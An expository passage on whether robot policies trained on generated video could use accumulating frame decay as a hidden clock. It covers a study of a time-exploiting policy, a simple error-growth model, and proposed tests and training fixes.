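The first condition, that quality changes with time, is often met. *WorldProbe* (2026) measured a clear decline in several video models, stronger in scene content than in visual quality, although the better models stayed usable. In *ForgeWM* (2026), some 22-second Minecraft videos developed colour faults that slowly spread. However, *WMPO* (2025) reports hundreds of frames without noticeable loss, and Wang and colleagues kept their robot simulator stable for more than ten minutes. Even so, a network might detect changes that people don't notice.

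The second condition is that time predicts the right action. Demonstrations often proceed at a steady pace, and *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) shows that policies can exploit this. In the paper's simulated task, a robot had to pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions in 89% of cases. The policy stored time-stamped past frames, sampled at even intervals.

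When the team made the robot pause twice for five seconds, its successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50, mostly because it pressed the button too early. Keeping the pauses out of its memory restored nearly all the successes. Speeding up the time stamps without any pause also made it stop early, and slowing them down made it repeat the movement too often. The policy evidently used time to measure progress. The study supports only the second condition because it didn't involve a video generator.

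A simple model shows when decay would make a good clock. Let eₜ be the amount of error in frame t, with e₀ = 0 for a real first frame, and

eₜ = r · eₜ₋₁ + s

where r is the share of the previous error that carries over and s is the new error in each frame. If r = 1, the error grows steadily, and its size reveals the frame number. If r = 0.9, the error levels off at 10s and reaches 90% of that after 22 frames. Later frames then look almost equally degraded, so the clock works only at the beginning. Training a video model to tolerate noisy input, as Wang and colleagues did, should lower r and weaken the cue.

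Suppose a robot in generated demonstrations always releases an object at around frame 90. A policy could learn to release the object when the image has decayed enough, even if it has no memory and receives one frame at a time. A real robot's camera image never decays, so judged by decay, every moment would look like the start of the task. The robot might then hold the object for too long or keep repeating an early movement.

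To test this, one could add the decay typical of early or late frames to the same camera image and check whether the policy chooses a different action. Training could also break the link between decay and progress. *WoVR* already starts some of its generated videos from critical moments in the middle of a task to keep errors from building up. As a side effect, the policy also sees late stages of the task in undamaged frames, which should make decay a less reliable sign of progress.
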